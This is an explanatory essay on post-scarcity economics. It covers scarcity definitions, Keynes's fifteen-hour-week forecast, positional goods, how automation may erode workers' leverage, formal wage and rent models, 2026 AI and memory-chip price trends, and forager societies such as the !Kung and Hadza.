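# Post-scarcity economics: power and coordination when production is cheap and automated

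## What cheap production would change and what it would leave scarce

Post-scarcity economics concerns how people would live, trade and govern themselves if machines could make most goods cheaply and with little human work. Economists, socialists, engineers and novelists have written about it. They disagree on a great deal, but they all start by assuming that ordinary things become so cheap that earning a living is no longer most people's main problem. People would still have to settle who owns the machines, who gets the things machines cannot make more of, and who commands the police and the army. No large society has lived this way, so the evidence must come from partial cases and models.

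The name "post-scarcity" is misleading, because scarcity has a technical meaning in economics. The British economist Lionel Robbins fixed that meaning in his 1932 *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, where he wrote that economics is about how people behave when they have various ends and only "scarce means which have alternative uses" to pursue them. Howson (2020), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*, says this is still the most widely used definition of economics.

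Scarcity in Robbins's sense requires that people want more than one thing, have limited time and means, and could use the same hour or plank for more than one of their wants. Manna from heaven may have been in short supply, he remarked, but if nobody could trade it or save it for later, there was nothing to economise. Air is a "free" good because it is so plentiful that nobody has to give up anything to use a cubic foot of it. Most things do require people to choose. Someone who wants both bread and sleep, and has twenty-four hours in the day, has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

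Taken literally, post-scarcity would mean that everything people want, including their own time, was as freely available as air. No machine could bring that about, and neither could abolishing money, since Robbins's definition also covers the executive of a communist society deciding how to divide labour between bread and entertainment. Few writers defend the literal version, though Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, comes close. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, reports his prediction that money will not matter by 2036. Musk reasons that people want money only for goods and services, and that robots will make more of both than anyone can consume. That reasoning works for bread but not for a particular house on a particular beach, which two people can both want however many robots they own.

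A more modest and defensible claim, better called "low scarcity", is that most ordinary goods and services would cost very little to produce, while some things would stay limited. Cost here means marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. A film may cost millions to make, but one more digital copy costs almost nothing. Highly automated production, in which machines do nearly all the work, including building and repairing machines, would move physical goods some way in the same direction. The cost of one more chair would fall towards the cost of the wood, energy and floor space. Its price might not fall as far, and ownership accounts for much of the gap. Competition between sellers drives prices down towards marginal cost, but a company with the only patent on a drug can charge many times what the pill costs to make.

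### Keynes's forecast and how it turned out

John Maynard Keynes made the classic forecast of low scarcity in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), two years before Robbins's definition. He wrote it at the start of the Great Depression and wanted readers to look past the slump. He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, which requires growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. Keynes thought the conditions for this growth already existed. Capital growing at 2 per cent a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, and technical efficiency was also improving by more than 1 per cent a year.

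Keynes then asked whether people would ever have enough, and he distinguished two sorts of need. Absolute needs, such as hunger, are those a person feels whatever other people have. Relative needs exist only because satisfying them lifts a person above others. Keynes granted that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general level. But he thought absolute needs could be met, perhaps soon, and that people would then turn their energies elsewhere. By "the economic problem" he meant the struggle for subsistence, which is not permanent because growth can end it. Growth cannot end the need to choose, which is what Robbins meant by the economic problem.

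Keynes expected "technological unemployment", his term for machines saving labour faster than people find new uses for it, but he thought it would be temporary. He believed that in the long run most people would still want some work to keep them contented, so he suggested, almost as an afterthought, sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts that made up the famous fifteen-hour week.

Keynes was right about income. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, checked the forecast against British records and found that income per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level, already within the range Keynes had predicted for 2030. Keynes had assumed no important wars and no important population growth, but incomes rose as he predicted even though the Second World War began nine years after his forecast and the world's population has roughly quadrupled.

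Working hours have fallen, but they are still far above the forecast of fifteen a week. British men worked about 48 hours a week in 1931 and about 35 in 2011, averaged over the whole year. In Switzerland, according to Avenir Suisse's *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock*, income has risen about sixfold since 1930, while the full-time week has fallen from roughly 47 hours to about 35, allowing for holidays.

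Crafts also counted hours over a whole adult life, which makes Keynes look better. A 20-year-old British man in 2011 could expect about 268,000 waking hours outside paid work, against 169,000 in 1931. That 58 per cent rise is more than Crafts thinks Keynes would have predicted, given what experts in the 1930s believed about lifespans. Nearly 70 per cent of the gain falls in retirement, and saving for those years gave people a reason to keep working long weeks before then. The hours outside paid work include housework, and the housework figure for 1931 is an educated guess. Leisure alone rose by between 37 and 48 per cent, less than Keynes would have expected.

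Economists disagree about whether growth shortens work. WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025) estimates that the world's working year has shrunk from about 3,200 hours to about 2,100 since 1800, and that people took 35 to 40 per cent of the gain in productivity as extra leisure and the rest as extra output. Gethin and Saez's *How Much Does the World Work?* (2026) finds no evidence that people of prime working age work less as countries get richer. The two results are partly compatible because Gethin and Saez average over all adults aged 20 to 59, with or without a job. In the United States that average is about 30 hours a week, as it was in 1900, because men's hours fell while more women took paid work. A series that covers only people in jobs can show a decline over the same period.

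Both teams give institutions a large role. The WID.world researchers credit trade unions and workers' parties with much of the reduction in working hours. Gethin and Saez point to schooling, public pensions and laws on working time, and find that income explains only a small fraction of the differences in hours between countries. Such comparisons cannot prove cause, but they are evidence against the view in Keynes's essay that free time arrives more or less by itself once a society is rich enough. Keynes said little about who would own the capital, and expected the money-makers to "carry all of us along with them into the lap of economic abundance". If unions, voters and legislatures brought about much of the reduction in hours, it matters what gave them the power to do so.

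### What machines cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) is about the relative needs that Keynes set aside. Hirsch's "positional economy" covers whatever is "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense", along with whatever gets worse through crowding as more people use it (quoted by his son Donald in *Note Biografiche*, a memorial to him). The rest is the material economy, where rising productivity can keep adding to supply. In the narrower sense that matters most here, a positional good is one whose value depends on others having less of it. A reference entry on the *positional economy* gives front seats at the opera and top jobs as examples, and adds that no rise in productivity can make everyone president of the company.

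Hirsch concluded in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of the same book, that as people get richer they care more about distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership, so each further increase in output does less to give them what they want. Many goods combine something that can be copied freely with something that stays scarce. Donald Hirsch recalls that when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put its course materials online, it stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education, which still requires a place given to a particular person.

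Cheap production also makes fixed things look dearer. Adam Smith worked through the arithmetic in the first book of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), *Of the Causes of Improvement in the productive Powers of Labour*. Suppose a day's labour comes to produce ten times as much in most trades but only twice as much in one. A pound of the slow trade's product will then exchange for five times as much of everything else as before. It seems five times dearer, although it takes half the labour it used to. Now replace the slow trade with something whose supply does not grow at all, such as a plot in the middle of a city. By the same arithmetic it exchanges for ten times as much. Whoever owns the plot collects a rent, which is income from owning something whose supply cannot easily be increased. (How far rents would rise and wages fall under full automation is a question for economists' formal models.)

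Land is the clearest example of something that stays limited, since machines can build upwards but cannot make more coastline. Raw materials are limited by what miners can reach and recyclers can recover. Energy supply has more room to grow. Sunlight delivers thousands of times the energy people now use, and robots could in principle build the panels, but panels take up land and metal, and the power available at any moment is limited. The atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon is also limited, and Donald Hirsch suggests treating emission rights as a positional good subject to crowding.

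Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think competition for these basic inputs could hurt people badly. In their extreme scenario, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and materials, and people can't afford even necessities although the economy is growing fast. Whether this happens depends heavily on who owns the AI systems and the land. The scenario shows that the cost of living may not fall even if production costs do.

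Human attention stays limited because a day has twenty-four hours. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) uses the example of Starbucks, which spent years automating its shops and trimming its staff, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and good seats with bringing customers back. This is decent evidence that some buyers will pay for a person when a machine could do the job. But it is one company whose customers mostly still earn wages, so it cannot show that hospitality would employ everybody.

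Rank is limited by definition, because not everyone can be first. Political authority is limited in the same way, but unlike someone with an opera seat, whoever has the final say over the law can also decide who gets the land, the energy and the seats.

### Why employers and rulers need people

Most people today get their share of what the economy produces by working for wages. This makes them economically dependent, meaning that they need something another party can withhold. Employers need workers too, but Adam Smith thought their need was less urgent. In the long run, he wrote, the workman may be as necessary to the master as the master is to him, but "the necessity is not so immediate". A landlord or manufacturer could live for a year or two on his savings, while many workmen could not last a week without work.

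The sociologist Richard Emerson later formalized this kind of observation in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), which treats power as a feature of a relationship rather than a person. A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants something B controls, and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which Emerson wrote as Pab = Dba. Dependence usually runs both ways, so Pba = Dab also holds, and the side that depends less has the advantage.

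The theory also says that a weaker party can respond by wanting the thing less, finding it elsewhere, making itself more valued by the stronger party, or joining with others to cut off the stronger party's alternatives. A trade union does the last of these. A mill can easily replace one weaver who walks out, but it has to stop if every weaver in town does. Weavers who can stop the mill have leverage, which is the ability to harm others by withdrawing something they need, such as work, taxes, votes or obedience.

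In Emerson's equations, an employer that can get the same work from a machine depends less on its workers, and their power over it falls by the same amount. Cheap goods make the workers less dependent on the employer, because they need less money to live on, but if every employer automates, they have nowhere else to earn even that smaller sum. They could end up needing very little and still having to get it from somebody who needs nothing from them. A strike would not help, because a union can persuade other weavers to stay at home but has no such influence over looms that run themselves. Automation could therefore make goods cheap while taking away ordinary people's main way of insisting on a share.

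Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have looked after their populations partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that wants a skilled workforce has a reason to build schools, and one that wants a willing army has a reason to extend political rights. Even dictators need people to staff the security services, and those people can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed may give people more influence over society than elections and consumer choice do, though it is less visible. They warn that AI could remove this source of influence from the economy and the state together.

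Drago and Laine make the argument more bluntly in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They expect powerful actors whose revenue comes from AI to stop investing in people, much as some governments that depend on oil revenue have done. They point out that markets now have a reason to invest in people because people are both the producers and the consumers.

The most common objection to this is that firms will always need customers. But customers need income, and if wages disappear, the spending can come from owners, governments or other firms. A better objection is that production may still have bottlenecks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that if some steps stay hard to automate, or the law reserves them for people, whoever has the remaining scarce abilities may capture most of the gains. That would preserve leverage for some workers, though perhaps not for many. The most serious objection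 is that states already support many people whose work they do not need, because of law, habit, electoral interest or sympathy. Drago and Laine's prediction is too confident on this point. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a society that did not rely on human work, which is reason both to worry and to be unsure.

Being needed has never been enough to give workers power. A slave-owner needs his slaves' work, but the slaves cannot withhold it and leave. Adam Smith noted that British law in his day forbade workmen to organize but let their masters do so, which took leverage from people whose work was in high demand. Because force can cancel the power that comes from being needed, any account of post-scarcity that covers only production is incomplete.

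### Three questions and four conditions

Writers on post-scarcity often treat three questions as one, though they have separate answers. The first is whether anyone still depends on something that another party can withhold. The second is how people coordinate their plans, whether by prices, votes, rules or command. The third is who can coerce others, either by force or by threatening to take away what they need.

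Coordination problems can remain even when goods are easy to produce, as London's roads show. Cheap cars worsen congestion because more people want to drive on the same streets. The city introduced a congestion charge. It could instead, as Donald Hirsch suggests, give every resident a fixed travel allowance and either permit or forbid trading. Each option would ration the streets but favour different people, so they could disagree over which to use even if nobody were poor or dependent.

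Coercion and dependence can also occur separately. A family that grows its own food depends on no employer but may still have to hand over a third of the harvest to armed men, while another person may rely entirely on a pension that no official has the legal power to stop. The investor Vinod Khosla responded to Musk's prediction about money by saying it would hold "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg reads this as a warning that producing plenty and distributing it are separate problems, which is correct on the evidence so far.

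A historical case would have to meet four conditions to be a close precedent for a highly automated society:

1. Material plenty. Most people can get ordinary goods at very little cost.
2. Production that needs few people's work. A strike by most of the population would not stop the supply of goods.
3. Force that needs few people's obedience. Rulers could put down resistance even if most soldiers and police refused to take part.
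4. A population of millions. In a band of fifty, people know each other and can argue, shame a bully or leave. Strangers in a large state mostly cannot.

A case should meet all four conditions at once, because any missing condition can leave people with leverage that full automation would remove. For example, a government that lives on mineral wealth may not need its citizens' labour, but if it still recruits soldiers from among them, it has to avoid enraging the soldiers' families. Its record shows what happens when people lose one kind of leverage and keep another. Even several such records can't show what would happen in a society where people had lost both, since the leverage they kept may explain the whole outcome. No known society meets all four conditions, but partial cases are still worth studying closely if each conclusion is limited to the conditions the case met.

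### How far automation has come by late 2026

Automation has gone furthest in work that people do on a screen. AI systems now write working software and carry out many office tasks from start to finish, though people still set the goals and check much of the result. Earlier computing mostly took over routine tasks, and economists used to sort jobs by how routine they were. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites early evidence that this sorting works less well for AI, because routine and non-routine office work are both exposed to automation. Exposure means what AI could do within a job, not how many jobs are lost, and a firm may take years to reorganise around a tool it already has.

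Physical production is still far from highly automated. Machines do most of the heavy work in a modern factory or on a large farm, but people still install, supply and repair them, and highly automated production would need machines to do that too. In Gethin and Saez's survey data, which cover 97 per cent of the world's population, about 59 per cent of people aged 15 and over still have a job, and they work an average of 43 hours a week.

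## Economists' models of an economy in which machines do the work

Full automation has not happened, so economists use models to study how it would affect wages. Each model is a short set of equations for what people own, what they can produce with it and what they buy. Economists can use a model to work out what would follow if machines did every task, but not whether that will ever happen. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what remains scarce once labour is plentiful.

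### When wages rise and when they collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, split all human work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task a human can.) Adding numbers ranks near the bottom, while walking over uneven ground ranks high, although people find it easy. As computing power grows, machines can do tasks higher in the ranking, and only people can do those that remain. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing much more of one does little to make up for a lack of another.

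In these models, automation affects wages in two opposite ways. When machines take over some tasks, output grows and the tasks that still need people become more valuable. But displaced workers also crowd into those tasks, which pushes pay down. The gain is larger at first, but the crowding eventually outweighs it. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85 per cent. Once machines can do ten tasks in eleven, a worker earns only what it costs to use a machine of the same capacity, because an employer can use either for the next job. Since wages in this example peak shortly before they collapse, rising wages are weak evidence that automation will stay good for workers.

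As long as some tasks still need people, saving can help wages recover, because it funds more machines per worker and so makes workers scarce again. The outcome depends on how fast new capital is built compared with how fast tasks are automated. With the values Korinek and Suh choose for saving and productivity, faster automation speeds up wage growth if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by less than 9 per cent a year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 per cent, the stock of machines cannot grow fast enough to keep up with automation, and wages collapse.

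Korinek and Suh also ran four simulations. In the business-as-usual one, the share of human-only tasks shrinks by 1 per cent a year without ever reaching zero, and output and wages both grow by about 2 per cent a year indefinitely. In two others, machines can do every task after twenty years or after five. Wages collapse before the last task is automated, in about the third year of the faster version. Output afterwards grows by 18 per cent a year, while wages stay flat at about 0.5 units of output, down from about 1.4 at the start. In the fourth simulation, a burst of automation leaves many tasks that are slow to automate. Wages collapse there too, but they recover from about the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make workers scarce again. The economy does well in the end, but many people have no savings to live on during the years of low wages.

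All of this assumes that people can keep building machines without running out of anything. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed input, such as land or minerals, that earns 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even in their business-as-usual scenario, and after about twenty-five years labour has no scarcity value left. Each new machine has less of the fixed input to work with, so eventually another machine isn't worth building. They hold other technology constant here. When they let AI speed up invention, wages and the returns to all other inputs rise, so this outcome is more a reason for worry than a forecast.

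### Comparative advantage and the cost of replacing a person

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, explains that even a collapsed wage stays above zero because a person who does a task frees computing power for other uses. An employer will pay at most the value of the computing that a machine would have needed for the task. If a machine could do an hour of bookkeeping with two dollars' worth of computing, a human bookkeeper could charge at most two dollars an hour.

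Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without it, and "supplementary" if it can. Producing energy, feeding people and policing are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and design are probably supplementary. In the model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people. People alone may still do some supplementary work, but its pay cannot rise above the cost of automating it, because firms would then automate it.

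Human labour therefore earns a shrinking share of national income, even if no wage falls. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. Today's computers are therefore equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, far fewer than the eight billion people alive. But the number of brains grows slowly if at all, while one estimate of the long-run limit for computers is 10⁵⁴ operations a second. If income is divided in proportion to computing power, nearly all of it will go to whoever owns the computers.

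The standard reason for expecting people to keep their jobs anyway is comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo worked out for trade between countries. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or route 50 deliveries in an hour, while a person can write one report or route ten deliveries. The AI is better at both. But using it to route one delivery means giving up two reports, while using the person means giving up only a tenth of a report, so total output is higher if the person handles deliveries. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss an extreme version in which AI systems are to people as people are to ants. Even then, trade might be worthwhile because the AI systems' time would have other uses.

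This argument is sound as long as the number of AI systems is limited, but it stops protecting wages when owners can keep adding more. If people did all the routing, the number of reports would multiply every year while the number of deliveries would not, because the supply of people is fixed. The shortage of deliveries would then limit the rest of the economy, and owners would gain by using machines for deliveries too. The cost of machine routing would then set the price of routing, and a human router could earn no more than that. The person would still have a comparative advantage, and would still have a job if the wage were enough to live on, but Ricardo's principle doesn't guarantee such a wage.

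Restrepo is more optimistic about total wages and argues that they cannot end up lower than before AGI. Workers could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce as they did before, so in a competitive economy employers outside the zone have to pay them at least as much in total. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if people in the zone also need land or energy and have to outbid the automated economy for it, but thinks AGI would expand the supply of both, which would limit any fall in wages.

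This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two models start from different points. Restrepo's economy before AGI runs on labour alone, whereas Korinek and Suh's workers start with plenty of machines and, after the collapse, earn exactly what they could have produced without any. In both models, full automation can lower pay to the value of unaided labour but not below it. That could still be a very large fall, since most of what a worker in a rich country earns depends on equipment that somebody else owns.

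### Prices, rents and a person who owns nothing

Lower wages would matter less if everything became cheap. Suppose a household spends 100 dollars, 80 on automated goods and 20 on something in fixed supply, such as land, with each good measured in units that initially cost one dollar. The price of automated goods then falls 100-fold, to one cent, while the price of land stays the same.

The household's response depends on its elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become relatively cheaper. At an elasticity of 1, they switch just enough to keep their spending shares constant. At 0.5 they switch less, and each good's weight in spending varies with the square root of its price. When the price of automated goods falls to one hundredth of its former level, their weight therefore falls to one tenth, from 80 to 8, while land's weight stays at 20. Land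 now takes 20 parts out of 28, or about 71 per cent of spending.

| | Income | Automated goods bought | Land bought | Land's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 | 80 units | 20 units | 20% |
| After, same wage | $100 | 2,857 units | 71 units | 71% |
| After, much lower wage | $5 | 143 units | 3.6 units | 71% |

A worker who keeps the old wage is about thirteen times better off. The last row shows a worker who owns nothing and whose wage has fallen to 5 dollars. She can buy nearly 80 per cent more automated goods than before, but less than a fifth as much land. If she needs at least ten units of land for a home and a share of a field, she can't afford them, even if automated goods are free. If she had no wage, she could buy nothing, however low the prices.

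The price of land would rise above one dollar, because households on the old wage now want 71 units each and there are still only 20 each. If total spending stays at 100 dollars per household, the price has to rise to about 4.2 times its old level, and land accounts for about 84 per cent of spending. The person on 5 dollars can then buy roughly as many automated goods as before automation but only one twentieth as much land, and the rest of the gain from automation goes to her landlord.

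These results depend heavily on the elasticity. If it were 1, land would keep its 20 per cent share however cheap everything else became. If it were 2, and the price of land were held at one dollar, land's share would fall to a quarter of one per cent, because people would spend nearly all their money on enormous quantities of automated goods.

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, turns this into a general test for when rents rise. People in Song's model own some of an all-purpose resource, which they can consume directly or use to make automated goods, and some of a fixed asset such as land. After paying for automated goods, they divide what remains between land and the all-purpose resource in a constant proportion. It follows that

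total rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

where M is the total stock of the all-purpose resource, q is the price of automated goods, X is the quantity people buy, and β/γ is how much they value land relative to the resource. Automation changes only qX, which is total real spending on automated goods. Rents therefore rise when that spending falls and fall when it rises.

Rent could go either way even when the price, q, is near zero, since the quantity bought, X, may grow faster than q shrinks. If bread halves in price, people don't eat twice as much, so they have more left to bid for land, but if computing halves in price, they may use three times as much and have less left. Real people will not divide their money in a constant proportion, so the formula can't predict the size of a rent. The reasoning about its direction is more reliable, because whatever people stop spending on one thing is available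 for something else.

Song also finds that the rent on a fixed stock of computer chips does not necessarily last. If demand has levelled off and improving software keeps getting more work out of the same chips, the rent falls towards zero. It lasts only while the chips limit how much of the automated good anyone can make.

### Goods that people want from other people

Human time is also fixed in supply, so the same arithmetic could support wages. If the 20 per cent in the worked example were spent on things that buyers wanted from a human being, workers rather than landlords would collect the 71 per cent. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect labour's share to vanish eventually, but they agree that it could rise for as long as some important goods and services still need people.

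The economist Alex Imas, who wrote the MIT FutureTech essay about Starbucks bringing back its baristas, thinks that once machines can make factory goods for almost nothing, buyers will spend more of their money on things they value because a particular person was involved. Before industry separated products from their makers, Imas points out, people knew the weaver who made their shirts and the baker who made their bread, and the maker's skill and reputation were part of what they bought.

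How much work this would leave for people depends on how strong the preference is. Restrepo doubts that it would last if machines were much better, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. They would not, but medicine favours Restrepo's argument because patients mostly want to get well. Someone hiring a wedding singer may specifically want a human. Korinek and Suh add that a society could reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. They find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

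Even if the remaining human jobs paid well, most people might not have one. Edhan and Hellman (2026) show in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* that average income per remaining job can hold steady or rise while the number of jobs and total labour income shrink. Workers could still sell services to each other, such as singing at weddings, but to pay for land and machine-made goods they would have to sell something to the people who own them. Their living would then depend on what those owners enjoyed.

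### What prices did in 2026

Prices in 2026 are a small real example of automation making one thing much cheaper and another more expensive. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model in January 2025, and 0.04 cents with another model less than eighteen months later.

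The price falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, but less than 5-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that sellers can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. These prices are for answering exam questions, not for doing jobs, and part of the fall may be a subsidy, since investors are covering AI companies' losses, as the economist Nils Lehr commented on the article. Even so, Restrepo's account implies that the most anyone could earn by answering such questions has dropped several hundredfold.

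Phones became more expensive because they use the same memory chips as data centres. In August, the market research company IDC forecast that the average phone would cost 581 dollars in 2026, up 27.6 per cent (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). In December, IDC forecast that the average price would rise another 16.5 per cent in 2027, to 682 dollars, and that phone sales would fall to 953 million, the fewest since 2012, as the memory shortage raised prices and cut supply (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

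Companies can increase the supply of memory chips, unlike that of land, by building more factories. Korinek and Suh expect chips to be a bottleneck in the short term and to earn ordinary returns once there are enough of them, though they warn that reaching that point may take a long time. Until then, Song's condition for a lasting rent applies, and chip makers can charge more because memory limits how much AI anyone can run. People who never use AI also pay the higher price, which is a mild version of what Kulveit and colleagues fear for land and energy.

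### Why existing wealth could become entrenched

If people earn little from wages, their income depends on how much capital they own. The capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers, has stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent in rich countries. Trammell and Patel explain this by comparing capital to hammers and labour to hands. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate capital, each unit earns less and workers become more valuable. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports this view for the American economy.

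Trammell and Patel therefore think the French economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past. Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this growth has been limited until now because extra hammers are worth less without extra hands to use them. A robot that needs no hands stays useful however many others there are, so full automation removes that limit and capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent.

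Wealth is already far more unequal than income. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half, and Trammell and Patel see no reason why more productive robots would make an ordinary house near Kansas City earn more.

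Full automation would also remove the usual ways for the poor to catch up with the rich. A person born poor can now earn a good wage or start a company, but neither would work if machines could do both jobs better than people. Family fortunes would then differ mainly in how fast they grew. Two equal fortunes growing at 10 and 8 per cent a year would differ sixfold after a century, and heirs to the smaller one could not close the gap by working. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines that make their workers more productive.

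Trammell and Patel conclude that, without heavy taxes on capital, "approximately everything will eventually belong to those who are wealthiest" when machines take over the work, or to their heirs. This is too strong as a forecast because it assumes generations without a ruinous war, a confiscation or a run of extravagant heirs, although Trammell and Patel expect family trusts to restrain the heirs. It also assumes that buyers will not care much about human involvement. And if land or minerals run short, as in Korinek and Suh's more pessimistic case, the return on machines falls until nobody wants to build more. That slows the growth of fortunes invested in machines and favours landowners. Trammell and Patel reply that natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income and may not become a serious constraint for a long time.

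Inequality could grow without poverty growing. In Korinek and Suh's simulations the automated economy grows by 18 per cent a year, and an asset that kept pace would be worth about 27 times as much after twenty years. Somebody who started with a few thousand dollars in the right shares could become comfortable while falling further behind the rich, but somebody who started with nothing would still have nothing. Whether people could buy bread would therefore depend more on whether they had any capital than on how much they had. Relative wealth would still matter for buying land, which goes to the highest bidder.

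### Where dependence goes

In these models, people would still be economically dependent under full automation. Most people, who now depend on an employer for wages, would instead depend on their own assets or, if they had none, on payments from someone who did, whether a relative, a charity or the state. In Song's model, a person's share of the scarce good is a weighted average of their share of the fixed asset and their share of all other purchasing power, so anyone with neither gets none of it.

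Someone who lives on payments has no work to withhold, and so has less leverage than a worker. In Edhan and Hellman's model, owners also need workers because workers' savings help pay for new machines. But at a point they call "breakaway", the income from machines produces enough saving to finance further automation on its own. After that, workers could not halt automation by ceasing to save either.

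These models do not show who would hold power. Korinek and Suh's equations have a single representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so when wages collapse the same household collects the profits. Restrepo leaves open whether the state should pay everyone an income or treat computing as a public resource. Trammell and Patel do discuss power, and think democracy could outlast the need for labour, but that argument is separate from their economics. All these economists assume that whoever owns a machine or a field gets the income from it. In practice that depends on courts and police, and on whether the people who own nothing put up with it.

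## Foragers who could feed themselves without an employer or a ruler

In the economists' models, a person who owns nothing has to live on wages or on payments from someone else. Some hunter-gatherers owned very little but needed neither, because they could walk out of camp and find their own food. The best studied are the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, who call themselves Ju/'hoansi, and the Hadza of Tanzania, both of whom lived without employers or rulers. Anthropologists have argued since the 1960s about whether they also lived well.

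### How long they worked and how well they ate

The anthropologist Richard Lee began fieldwork among the !Kung of Botswana in 1963, when they still lived mainly by foraging. For four weeks in July 1964 he noted when each person in one camp left to look for food and when they came back. Adults spent about 2.4 days, or 20 hours, a week looking for food. Lee (2013) explains in *The Dobe Ju/'hoansi* that wild plants were varied and plentiful, especially the mongongo, a fruit with a nutritious nut that grew near every waterhole and was available all year. A camp used up the nuts within 1.5 kilometres in the first week, within 3 in the second and within 5 in the third.

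Marshall Sahlins, another anthropologist, used Lee's figures and some from Australia to argue that hunter-gatherers were the "original affluent society". In *The Original Affluent Society*, he wrote that people can satisfy their wants "either by producing much or desiring little". Keynes expected plenty to come from producing much, but Sahlins thought foragers already had it because they desired little. He estimated that they spent only three to five hours a day getting food.

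Kaplan, in *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (2000), collected the evidence against this picture. Lee's 20 hours covered only hunting and gathering. When Lee added cooking, butchering, fetching water and firewood, and making tools, the total came to 44.5 hours a week for men and 40.1 for women. Lee replied that people in industrial countries also do about 40 hours of chores a week on top of their jobs, so the !Kung may still have worked less. But his totals leave out child care, and women did over 90 per cent of that.

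The Australian figures are weaker still. The most informative come from a group of nine adults with no children to feed, whom researchers persuaded to leave a mission station and live off the land for eleven days. By the fifth day, several of the men were so tired of the food that they left to buy flour and rice.

The !Kung were also often hungry. The demographer Nancy Howell, whom Kaplan quotes, spent two years with them and found them very thin and complaining of hunger at all times of the year. She thought hunger probably contributed to many deaths from infection. Lee's survey ended on 1 August, just as the leanest months were beginning. In 1974 high winds destroyed most of the nut crop in one area, and by August people there were chatting and mending tools because they saw nothing worth hunting or gathering. Howell agrees that the !Kung had a great deal of leisure, but about half of their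 children died and life expectancy at birth was about thirty years, so they were not affluent in any ordinary sense.

Later data partly support Sahlins on working hours. Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019), in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, used 45,019 observations of 863 adults in eight small-scale societies. Researchers had visited random people at random times and written down what they were doing. Counting housework and child care, men who produced nothing for the market worked about 45 hours a week, and men who worked entirely for the market worked about 55. Women worked nearly 55 hours in both cases.

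Neither the !Kung nor the Hadza was in the sample. The only group close to full-time foraging, the Efe of central Africa, worked the second least, even after Bhui and colleagues added fourteen industrial countries. *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time* (Dyble, Thorley and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern among the Agta of the Philippines, where people who did more farm work had less leisure. Sahlins was therefore probably right that some foragers worked less than other people, but he exaggerated how much less.

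No employer or chief could stop the !Kung from feeding themselves, which matters more for economic dependence than how long they worked each week.

### Food, weapons and the option of leaving

The anthropologist James Woodburn, who worked with the Hadza, explained in 1982 why they and five similar peoples had no rulers. P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies* reprints much of his argument. He called these societies "immediate-return" because people ate what they found on the same day or soon after, and used simple tools they could easily replace. Farmers and herders have "delayed-return" systems, and so do foragers who build fish weirs or fill storehouses. They put in work months before they get anything back, and meanwhile they need other people to help tend and protect the crop or herd. This creates lasting obligations, and it gives whoever controls the store something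 to withhold.

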